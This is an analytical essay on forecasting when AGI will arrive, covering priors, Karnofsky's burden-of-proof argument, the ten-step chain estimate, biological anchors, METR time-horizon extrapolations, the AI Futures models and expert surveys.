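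The hard part is usually judging how surprising the evidence would be if AGI were still far away. Suppose some achievement was certain to have happened by now if AGI is less than ten years off. To raise the odds of AGI within ten years by a factor of 37, it must have had less than a 3% chance of happening by now if AGI is further off. An impressive system can therefore be weaker evidence than a duller result, if such systems could easily appear decades before AGI and the duller result was very unlikely to come so early.

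For example, suppose someone thinks, to use invented figures, that machines able to write good software would exist by now in 75% of the cases where AGI is within ten years and in 5% of the cases where it isn't. Seeing such machines then multiplies their odds of AGI within ten years by 15. If they started from Laplace's rule, the chance rises to 68%, which gives a short median. If they started from the 1/300 prior, it rises only to 29%. Two people could therefore agree about how strong this evidence is and still disagree about whether AGI will probably arrive within a decade, because they started from different priors.

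Several weaker observations can together provide equally strong evidence. Five independent observations, each twice as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't, multiply the odds that it is near by 32. But scores on different capability tests tend to rise together when a better model comes out, so multiplying by a factor for each test counts the same progress several times.

Published results could provide a factor of 37 if they were surprising enough. But the arithmetic counts against anyone with a short median who can't name evidence of roughly that strength or defend a much more favourable prior.

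### Karnofsky on the burden of proof

Some people would start from a much lower prior than any of these, because the claim that AI will transform the world this century sounds so wild to them that it would need overwhelming proof. Karnofsky first reacted the same way and tried to work out what could justify that reaction. He thinks there is usually a simple way of looking at such a claim that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, if a founder says her startup will be the next Google, we think of all the other startups whose founders expected the same. In 2021 he defended a more than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060, and about two-thirds by 2100.

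One such prior treats every century as equally likely to be the most important in history. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, each century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. By comparison, Karnofsky gave a 15–30% chance that this century is the most important, in one sense or another.

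He replies that this century was not picked at random. If humanity has billions of years ahead, we live very near the beginning, when a century is more likely to matter. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and digital computers are less than a century old. He suggests that it is reasonable to put a 10% chance on people launching a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, or 1 in 1,000 per century. By his count, that is still about 100 times lower than his forecast, so he accepts that a burden of proof remains.

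Critics answered that a tiny prior for "the most important century" does not imply a tiny prior for transformative AI, because AI could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did and still be followed by several changes just as large. They were objecting to Karnofsky's framing, but their objection also weakens the sceptic's argument, since forecasting AGI doesn't require claiming that this century is more important than every other.

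Being early in the history of computing doesn't show that transformative AI is close, either. Ada Lovelace wrote about programs for Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1843, about a century before anyone built a general-purpose digital computer.

The prior from economic growth bears more directly on short medians. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, whereas the AI Karnofsky has in mind might make it grow by 100% a year or more. If such a large change were close, one would expect growth to be speeding up already, and in rich countries it wasn't. Karnofsky calls this argument reasonable and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. This concession matters because 2036 is now only ten years away. His burden-of-proof argument was meant to defend forecasts several decades long, so it doesn't show that a median of 2030 is reasonable.

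For longer forecasts, he replies that growth looks steady only over the past two centuries. Over thousands of years it has mostly accelerated, and one projection of that longer trend reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Its author warns that it should be read loosely, partly because the model can't fully account for the industrial revolution. Critics added that the recent slowdown is unusual. The world economy has doubled about three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from roughly 6% to 3%, but in earlier history three doublings normally brought faster growth. Karnofsky replied that economic trends alone would give him perhaps a 5–10% chance of a growth explosion this century. The rest of his confidence came from evidence about AI.

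Karnofsky also objects to demanding overwhelming proof as a general rule, because presumably some people will live in the most important century, and the rule would lead them to deny it. In a companion essay, *AI Timelines*, he replies to readers who would rather wait until a mature field of experts agrees. He says that no such field exists and that waiting for one could mean acting too late. This is an argument about when to act, not about how likely transformative AI is. A 10% chance of something enormous can justify a lot of preparation, but the high stakes are not evidence that the chance is 50%.

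### Ten steps that all have to succeed

The low priors so far use little or no information about AI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) reaches an even lower figure by looking at the details. The paper was written for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. Sanders was working at OpenAI at the time, so evidently not everyone at a leading laboratory has a short median.

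"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" divides the route to transformative AGI into ten steps and estimates the chance that each happens by 2043, given that the earlier ones have.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
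| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give 0.4%. They say that getting above 10% would take inputs that feel unreasonably high.

The ten figures have the same product as ten steps at 58% each. For the product to reach 10%, the typical step would have to be 79%, and for 50% it would have to be 93%. Whether 79% is unreasonable depends on the step. Someone who gave the cost step 60% and all the others between 80% and 97% could get about 17%. Those numbers are optimistic, but none is obviously absurd. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that almost any framework that multiplies ten probabilities will give a low answer.

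The usual objection to such chains is that the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there are ten steps, each with a 58% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.4%. But suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy, with a 90% chance for each step, or hard, with a 26% chance for each. The average for each step is still 58%, but the chance that all ten succeed is now 17%, about 40 times higher. Each success makes it more likely that AGI is easy, so the second step has a 76% chance if the first succeeds, and the third has an 85% chance if the first two succeed.

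Multiplying is still correct if each figure fully reflects the earlier successes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that theirs do. For example, they expect chip factories to go up much faster in a world on course for AGI, and they raised that estimate accordingly. They also argue that some of the correlations are negative, because visible progress towards AGI would make regulation and war more likely. This is a serious answer, so correlation alone isn't enough reason to dismiss the paper. But people find it hard to estimate a step as if the four or five before it had really succeeded, and if they adjust too little at each step, the errors multiply.

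The cost step has the most effect on the total. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that current hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expect hardware to improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years, so an AGI would pass this step only if it needed about a thousandth of the computation a brain does. They are very unsure how much it would need, and put an 80% chance on a figure between one ten-thousandth of the brain's and 10,000 times the brain's. A bell curve with that spread on a logarithmic scale gives a 17% chance of passing, close to their 16%.

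Open Philanthropy used an estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for the brain, at least 100,000 times lower. Putting that into the same calculation raises the probability of the cost step to about 74%, but the final probability rises only to 1.8% because nine other steps remain.

Changing the definition makes more difference. The contest asked about AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean AI that companies had already deployed at scale. Even a superhuman AGI wouldn't count if it were expensive. Many short medians are for something easier. Kokotajlo's, for instance, is for AI that can do mental work, which doesn't require cheap robots. A very expensive AGI in one laboratory also doesn't require a running cost of $25 an hour or a huge expansion of chip production. Dropping those three steps and leaving the other figures alone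 gives a 9% chance by 2043, which is more than 20 times the headline figure but still far from a short median.

A chain of steps can also miss alternative routes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they kept the steps general enough to cover different kinds of AI. The step about learning is the most open to question, since even an AI that learned a job slowly would have to learn it only once, and its owners could then copy the AI.

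Needing many steps doesn't always make AGI less likely in the near future. Open Philanthropy's report models AGI as several independent achievements, while keeping the chance of success in the first century of research at about 25%. With one achievement, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2%, and with a hundred it was 6.9%. The extra steps make success in the early decades almost impossible, which pushes probability into later decades, including the present one. The person in isolation knows only that at least one step is unfinished, and it may be the last. The number of steps justifies a low forecast only if one knows that several difficult ones remain, and the yearly notes don't contain that information.

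## Whether public trends are enough to reach a short median

The person in isolation learned how much effort went into AI, but not what the resulting systems could do. Trend models add that information. They take a quantity that rises as AI improves, such as computing power or the length of task that AI can finish, and estimate when it will reach the level AGI requires. The estimate depends on the quantity's present value, its growth rate and the level required. Published data can supply the first two, but the third is still a guess.

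### What went wrong with biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report was the most influential early model of this kind. It measured progress in effective compute, the number of calculations available for training an AI, adjusted for how efficiently the training algorithms use them. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive system at the time, had taken about 10²³ calculations to train. Cotra made several guesses, based on biology, about how many calculations it would take to train a transformative AI. Some started from the computation a human brain performs and varied by whether the AI had to plan seconds, weeks or years ahead. Another counted the computation in all animal brains over the whole of evolution. She averaged the guesses, giving more weight to the more likely ones, and got a median in the early 2050s.

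Many critics attacked the biological assumptions in Cotra's model. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander concludes that these assumptions did little harm to the forecast. The highest and lowest guesses roughly cancel out, and using only the most plausible one, based on a brain that plans hours to days ahead, hardly changes the date. The serious mistake was underestimating the growth of effective compute. Cotra, and Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year. In 2025 John Crox checked this against Epoch AI data and found that it had grown 10.7-fold a year.

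Most of the gap came from algorithms. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch's figure was about 200%. Her main source was a study which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because she thought progress would be harder on a transformative AI than on a simple benchmark. But later research found much faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers had already found most of the savings. Cotra had warned that she'd spent less time on this input than on any other main component of the model.

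By a rough calculation, this moves the date from 2042 to 2032. Alexander puts the total growth the model required at about twelve factors of ten. Starting from 2020, that takes 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and just under 12 years at 10.7-fold. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress raises the yearly growth to about 8-fold and gives 2033.

The full models are more complicated, but Crox got a similar answer when he put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's version, which then predicted AGI in 2030. Davidson had already cut ten years from the median, bringing it to 2043, by allowing for AI that speeds up AI research. The corrected inputs therefore account for about 13 years of the move from the 2050s to 2030.

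One reader of Alexander's essay suspected that Cotra's conclusion had come first, and that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had little choice of rate because she had only one suitable study to work from. The reader answered that Cotra could have adjusted other inputs, since she later shortened her timelines by changing about five of them. It is hard to see how an outsider could settle this, but the same suspicion applies to the corrected model, which produced 2030 when many people already expected AGI around then.

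The corrected model keeps the original estimate of how much computation AGI needs, which nobody can check until AGI exists. If AGI needs a thousand times more computation than the model assumes, the date moves back about three years at the measured growth rate. At Cotra's rate, it would have moved back more than five. An error in the estimate shifts the date less when growth is faster, as long as the growth continues.

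Cotra's model produced a long forecast that understated the uncertainty in its inputs. It gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as today's typical median date. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, called the model overconfident because it used single fixed values for the halving time of computing prices and for algorithmic efficiency, when both were uncertain and could change.

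### Extrapolating METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons directly measure what AI can do, so a forecaster who uses them doesn't have to guess how computing power turns into ability. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. An agent's 80% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it an 80% chance of success.

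METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible faster pace at one doubling every four months. The 80% horizon has followed a very similar trend. It had reached about 3.1 hours by May 2026 on the chart in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

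Suppose the finish line is an AI that can do a task taking a person one work-year, or 2,000 hours. That is 645 times the 3.1-hour horizon, so the horizon has to double 9.3 times. The table gives the wait from May 2026 for this finish line and three others. It includes a 12-month doubling time, which is much slower than METR has measured.

| Finish line | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
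|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 5.7 | 1.9 years (2028) | 3.4 years (2029) | 5.7 years (2032) |
| One work-year | 9.3 | 3.1 years (2029) | 5.4 years (2031) | 9.3 years (2035) |
| Ten work-years | 12.7 | 4.2 years (2030) | 7.4 years (2033) | 12.7 years (2039) |
| 100 work-years | 16.0 | 5.3 years (2031) | 9.3 years (2035) | 16 years (2042) |

The choice of finish line affects the date about as much as the doubling time does. Raising the finish line from one work-year to 100 at the fast pace adds 2.2 years, while slowing the doubling time to seven months and keeping the finish line at one work-year adds 2.3. But every date in the two columns based on METR's measurements is less than ten years away. So anyone who accepts one of these finish lines and expects the trend to continue can get a short median from public data and a plain exponential.

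Some forecasters have reached a short median from public trends. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, says that horizons are growing tenfold a year and takes this to suggest a median of about three years to AGI. It also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies spend a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. That slowdown wouldn't make the median long. If the doubling time is four months until the end of 2027 and seven months after that, the horizon reaches one work-year in 2030 and 100 work-years in 2034.

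People disagree about how long a time horizon AGI requires. Alexander doubts that it needs a horizon of several years, because people can split most long projects into shorter pieces. Companies finish long projects even though employees leave partway through. But METR's tasks are easier than most real work of the same length, because they are self-contained and a computer can mark the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. METR also measures human times using people who are new to the project, like a freelancer in their first week. If a person who already knew the project would need only a quarter of the time, AI needs two more doublings to reach the required horizon, which adds 8 to 14 months.

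AI may be much further behind on other kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but with different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If some necessary skill has a horizon a hundred times shorter, it lags by 2.2 years at the fast pace and 3.9 years at the slow one. Most of the dates in the table would still count as short with this delay added, provided the lagging skill improves as fast as the others.

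The benchmark trend may not hold for real research. Naam reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. He thinks benchmarks are biased towards clear-cut tasks because a computer can mark them. If the doubling time for real research is closer to a year, the last column of the table applies, and the median is short only for the nearer finish lines.

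The extrapolation also goes well beyond the range METR could measure. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The horizon reaches 16 hours after 2.4 doublings, so about seven of the 9.3 doublings needed to reach a work-year lie above that limit. METR tried to extend the range in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added far longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

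Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a good reason not to trust the long-run trend too much, since part of it covers that easier range. But it doesn't explain the fast growth since early 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then, with a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes in METR's original paper.

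### The AI Futures models

The AI Futures Project starts from METR's trend but allows for faster-than-exponential growth and for AI speeding up its own development. Its first model, published with *AI 2027* in 2025, forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that would do an AI researcher's coding much faster and more cheaply than a person. A computational physicist who writes as titotal reviewed the model's code and published a long critique, mostly about the shape of the growth curve.

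In one version of the model, the 80% horizon started at 15 minutes in 2025. The first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then:

45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* gets. The horizon becomes infinite at that point, so the curve passes any finite threshold in under four years. Two of the forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland, chose thresholds of 1.5 months and ten years of working time, respectively. The curve reaches the first after 29 months and the second after 37. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, it would take 45 and 73 months. The starting point also mattered surprisingly little. When someone changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely date was still in 2026, though its median was 2035.

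The forecasters defended this curve mainly by arguing that a person needs few new skills to go from one-month projects to two-month ones, while going from one day to two is a bigger step. titotal doubted this because a tutorial may get an amateur through a week's work, but a year-long project usually needs someone with years of experience. He also objected that the forecasters had fixed the 10% figure with no allowance for uncertainty, even though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

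Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. He admitted several mistakes, withdrew one of the arguments for faster-than-exponential growth and awarded titotal $500. He agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but defended modelling things that nobody can yet measure, because leaving them out would also be a guess. He argued that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. An updated version of the model had medians of 2029 and 2030 and still gave a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. When another reader suggested that the forecasters had tuned the model to fit their intuitions, Lifland said he had tried not to but probably had done so to some extent.

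titotal's critique does a lot of damage to 2027 as a result derived from data. It does much less to short medians in general, because they don't need the unusual curve. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the same starting point reaches Jurkovic's finish line in about 2028 and Lifland's in about 2031. With METR's seven months, the dates are about 2031 and 2034. The horizon has doubled fewer than four times since the model's starting point, which is too few to tell the curves apart.

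The project's next model, the AI Futures Model, forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive. It first estimates how much effective compute such a system needs, originally based on the METR horizon it would have. It then simulates how quickly effective compute will grow, including any help from AI. In April 2026, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

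Among other changes, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. With simple exponential growth from 3.1 hours, the faster doubling brings a three-year horizon forward by about 16 months, and requiring only a one-year horizon saves another six. He based the new doubling time largely on METR's new measurements, while the lower horizon requirement was a judgement he made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

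Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's new figures but rejects accelerating growth can use a plain exponential and still get mid-2029, only about a year later than his median. Most of that difference presumably comes from the acceleration in his forecast.

By August the forecasters had become less happy with time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they wrote that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite horizon does. They added two other ways to set the threshold. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies.

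The uplift method extrapolates the part of the uplift above 1, since an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months and the uplift for an Automated Coder at 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives mid-2028 again. If the current uplift is 1.04, which AI Futures Project reports as roughly his lower bound, it takes 8.9 doublings and the date is 2030. The doubling time is the weaker input because it relies heavily on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up.

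All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. It is a fairly weak reason, because the methods share a simulation of effective compute and the same few people chose the inputs to each. They said they tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had already seen those of the simple uplift model. They also admitted they might have been biased towards their existing views.

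In August, Kokotajlo still gave only even odds that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast to 2027 in November. That revision depends less on public trends than on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. But the forecasters' medians for the Automated Coder were already short in April.

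### Whether success carries over to novel work

Extrapolating a benchmark trend doesn't show that AI will learn to do tasks unlike those on the benchmark. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debate this point. Demski thinks there is about a 50% chance that, by 2029, we will have general AI that rapidly improves itself without limit. Benson-Tilsen, whose published median was around 2075, doesn't see how anyone could be that confident.

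Benson-Tilsen questions an inference that he sees behind the case for short timelines. It holds that because AI can do many new tasks each year, current research will soon produce systems that can also do truly novel ones, even if AI is still much worse at those. He argues that a system could learn thousands of tasks from what people have written and still be unable to come up with ideas of its own. Children, he says, mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and only later learn the word for it, and language models don't learn like that. He thinks that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, and that evolution found them through an enormous search while people have so far found few.

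Demski compares GPT-1's writing roughly to a primary-school pupil's, GPT-4's to an undergraduate's and Claude 3 Opus's to a graduate student's. He argues from this trend that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near the human level. Benson-Tilsen replies that stopping there would be unsurprising, because the models learned from human writing. Demski accepts that this defeats the argument as he first put it.

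Demski's better argument is that companies have already changed their methods when the old ones reached their limits. A model that imitates text can't do better than the text it learns from. Training on human ratings raised that limit to whatever people can recognise as good. Training on problems with checkable answers raised it again, since the model can find solutions nobody has shown it. Those two major changes came within about two years, and Demski expects more. Two changes are a small sample, but they are some evidence that researchers can find the missing ideas faster than Benson-Tilsen expects.

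Someone at their live debate objected that Demski was answering each known weakness when he should also expect weaknesses nobody has noticed. Demski replied that researchers can keep trying until something works. He added that they don't have to fix everything themselves, because AI can help with the rest once it is good enough at AI research.

Demski admits his own median depends on whom he has talked to lately. It is decades away after he talks to Benson-Tilsen and a few years away after he talks to Kokotajlo. This doesn't make either argument wrong, but it suggests that a 50% chance by 2029 is much less settled than it sounds.

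He also agrees that language models had serious weaknesses, and gives two examples from mathematics. They explained category theory, a very abstract branch of the subject, about as well as a textbook but made basic mistakes when he asked something unusual. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, they produced a plausible one with a subtle logical error, which newer versions only made harder to spot.

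The second example now looks out of date. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. By his account, Anthropic then cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the formal statement accurately expresses the hypothesis, this checking rules out the hidden errors Demski complained about. Toby Ord, who is more sceptical of short timelines, was impressed by an earlier result, in which AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős by linking two areas of mathematics not previously known to be related.

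These results are hard to describe as repeating a textbook, so Benson-Tilsen can no longer cite new theorems as something AI fails to produce. But proofs are clear examples of checkable answers, which the newest training methods need. Ord points out that mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and invent new fields, as Claude Shannon did with information theory, and he has not seen AI do either.

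Results outside mathematics are mixed. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But AI Futures Project cites preliminary work by P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. That test used tasks with checkable answers, so it doesn't show whether the skill carries over to open-ended research.

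So the induction has held up better than Benson-Tilsen expected on work a computer can check, but much less well on other work. How short a median this supports depends largely on what AI research involves. If the research is mostly trying small changes and keeping the ones that improve a score, current methods may be enough to automate it. Ord thinks it may also need rare conceptual ideas, in which case faster coding would help less than you would expect from the uplift figures.

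### Trends without a clear finish line

Ord has listed 14 mistakes he often sees in discussions of AI timelines, and several concern extrapolation. People treat the current benchmark as the last one AI has to pass, though there may be one more layer of ability after it, or ten. They assume AI's inputs will keep growing at the same rate and that different abilities will arrive together. They also treat the date when something could happen as the date when it will. He says that even if METR's trend continues perfectly, nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AGI.

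His point about inputs is a reason to expect slower doublings. Companies increased computing power partly by spending more and by taking over chip-making capacity that had served other customers. They can't keep doing either indefinitely, and new factories take years to build. Each year's new books and papers also add little to the text that models have already learned from. Outside mathematics and coding, practice is often slow and expensive. For example, an AI learning to run a café by trial and error might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

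A forecaster can be very unsure what time horizon would amount to AGI and still have a short median. Suppose, with invented figures, that they think the required horizon could be anywhere from one work-year to 10,000, and they give each factor of ten the same probability. Their median for the required horizon is 100 work-years, which METR's trend reaches in 2031 if the horizon doubles every four months and in 2035 if it doubles every seven. If they also give a 30% chance that no horizon on tasks like METR's would amount to AGI, the trend has to pass about 720 work-years before their overall probability reaches 50%. That happens in 2032 at the faster pace and in 2037 at the slower one.

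The second date is just past the ten-year threshold and close to Ord's own median of 2038. To reach it from METR's data, a forecaster has to assume the slower pace, be very uncertain about what horizon is enough, and allow a substantial chance that the benchmark leaves out something essential. Each of these assumptions is reasonable, but so are the ones that lead to 2032. A forecaster who put the chance that no horizon is enough above 50% could not get a median from the trend and would need other evidence.

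## What surveys and forecasting panels report

A trend model gives a date only after the forecaster has decided how much AI still has to achieve, so it helps to know what other informed people expect. The best-known groups of researchers and forecasters give later dates than Kokotajlo. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times. In the latest survey, their combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. That figure depends on several choices about wording and calculation, some of which can move it by decades. It therefore shouldn't be read simply as the date experts believe in, and a forecaster with a median of 2030 has not necessarily rejected expert opinion.

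### What an "expert median" is

Suppose three experts forecast the arrival of AGI. Ana spreads her probability evenly over the next 10 years, Ben over the next 60 and Carla over the next 200. Their medians are 5, 30 and 100 years away.

One way to combine the three forecasts is to take the middle median, which is Ben's 30 years. Another is to average the three probabilities for each date and find when the average reaches 50%. By year 23, Ana's probability is 100%, Ben's is 38% and Carla's is 12%, which average to 50%. The expert median is therefore 30 years by the first method and 23 years by the second, although none of the three has a median of 23 years.

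| | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 years | 1 to 9 years |
| Ben | 30 years | 6 to 54 years |
| Carla | 100 years | 20 to 180 years |
| Average of their probabilities | 23 years | 2.5 to 140 years |

The averaged forecast is so wide because it includes the disagreement among the three people as well as each person's own doubts. Ben is the middle expert, but his forecast doesn't include that disagreement.

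To combine forecasts, AI Impacts averages respondents' probabilities, while the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a large panel of experts and superforecasters, reports the median panellist's answer. Averaging the years themselves would not work, as Adamczewski (2024) found when he reanalysed AI Impacts' 2023 survey in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The median respondent said it would take 50 years for HLMI to become 90% likely, but a few people gave such large numbers that the mean was about 457,000 years.

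### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. Its 2016 and 2022 surveys covered two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and almost all of their questions were identical (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). The 2023 survey covered six venues and had 2,778 respondents, whose answers Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

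AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses (10%), of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

| Survey | Date with a 50% chance of HLMI | Years away |
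|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The median forecast wait fell by 27 years over an eight-year period, though none of the four medians is short. Most of the change in the forecast date came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT was released during that time, but the 2023 survey also drew from a wider pool of venues, so the two samples weren't quite alike.

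A 10% response rate biases the results if the people who answer have different views from those who don't, and a large sample doesn't fix that. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts also thinks its survey probably under-represents researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems, because these companies publish less and less at the venues it uses.

Including those researchers would probably have made the dates earlier. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed Anthropic staff and American adults. They found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff also thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their present work by 2030, while only 5% of American workers thought this about theirs. Because the survey compared staff with the general public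 rather than with academic researchers, it suggests which way the dates would move but not how far. It also doesn't show whether the staff are better informed or whether people who expect AI soon are more likely to join Anthropic.

The survey is also old for this field. Its respondents answered almost two years ago, before most of the increase in METR's time horizons that now makes the trend look steep.

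A much smaller and more recent survey gives far earlier dates. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. Of these, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% expected it in three to five years, so the median answer is three to five years. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a far lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply. I would not put much weight on the exact percentages, because there were so few respondents and there is no sign that they are typical of the field.

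About 52% of the survey's respondents thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought AGI already existed or was at most five years away, at least 18% must have believed both. Evidently, some researchers don't think needing a breakthrough means a long wait.

### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts asked about dates in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents said how many years it would take until the event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the fixed-years format, they gave the chance that it would happen within, say, 10, 20 and 40 years. Each format went to half of the respondents. AI Impacts also described the event in two ways. Some respondents forecast HLMI, which is worded in terms of tasks, and others forecast full automation of labour, which is worded in terms of occupations.

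These are the median answers from 2023, before any curve-fitting or averaging, as Adamczewski gives them:

| Question | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
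| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

In the HLMI column, people who were asked to name a year gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. People who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities gave only a 30% chance within 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40. The time to a 10% chance also doubled, from 5 years to 10. Adamczewski found that the fixed-years format also gave later dates for single occupations such as retail salesperson.

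Changing "tasks" to "occupations" has an even larger effect, reducing the estimated chance within 20 years from 30% to 2%. In the combined results, the gap between the median dates for tasks and occupations shrank from 69 years in 2023 to 56 in 2024, when the median date for full automation of labour was 2098.

Sarma and colleagues list the 2023 gap among the framing effects that limit expert surveys. Slow adoption by firms shouldn't account for it, because both definitions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". But AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first answered questions about automating particular occupations, and thinking about surgeons, for example, may have made it harder to imagine a machine doing everything. These differences could explain part of the gap, but it would be surprising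 if they explained half a century of it. AI Impacts says it doesn't know why the gap is so large.

Taken together, the 2023 medians imply that AI will do everything better than people, including AI research, for two human generations before it can do every job. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked what the respondents could be picturing, and guessed that they hadn't thought about it very hard and had assumed life would go on more or less as normal.

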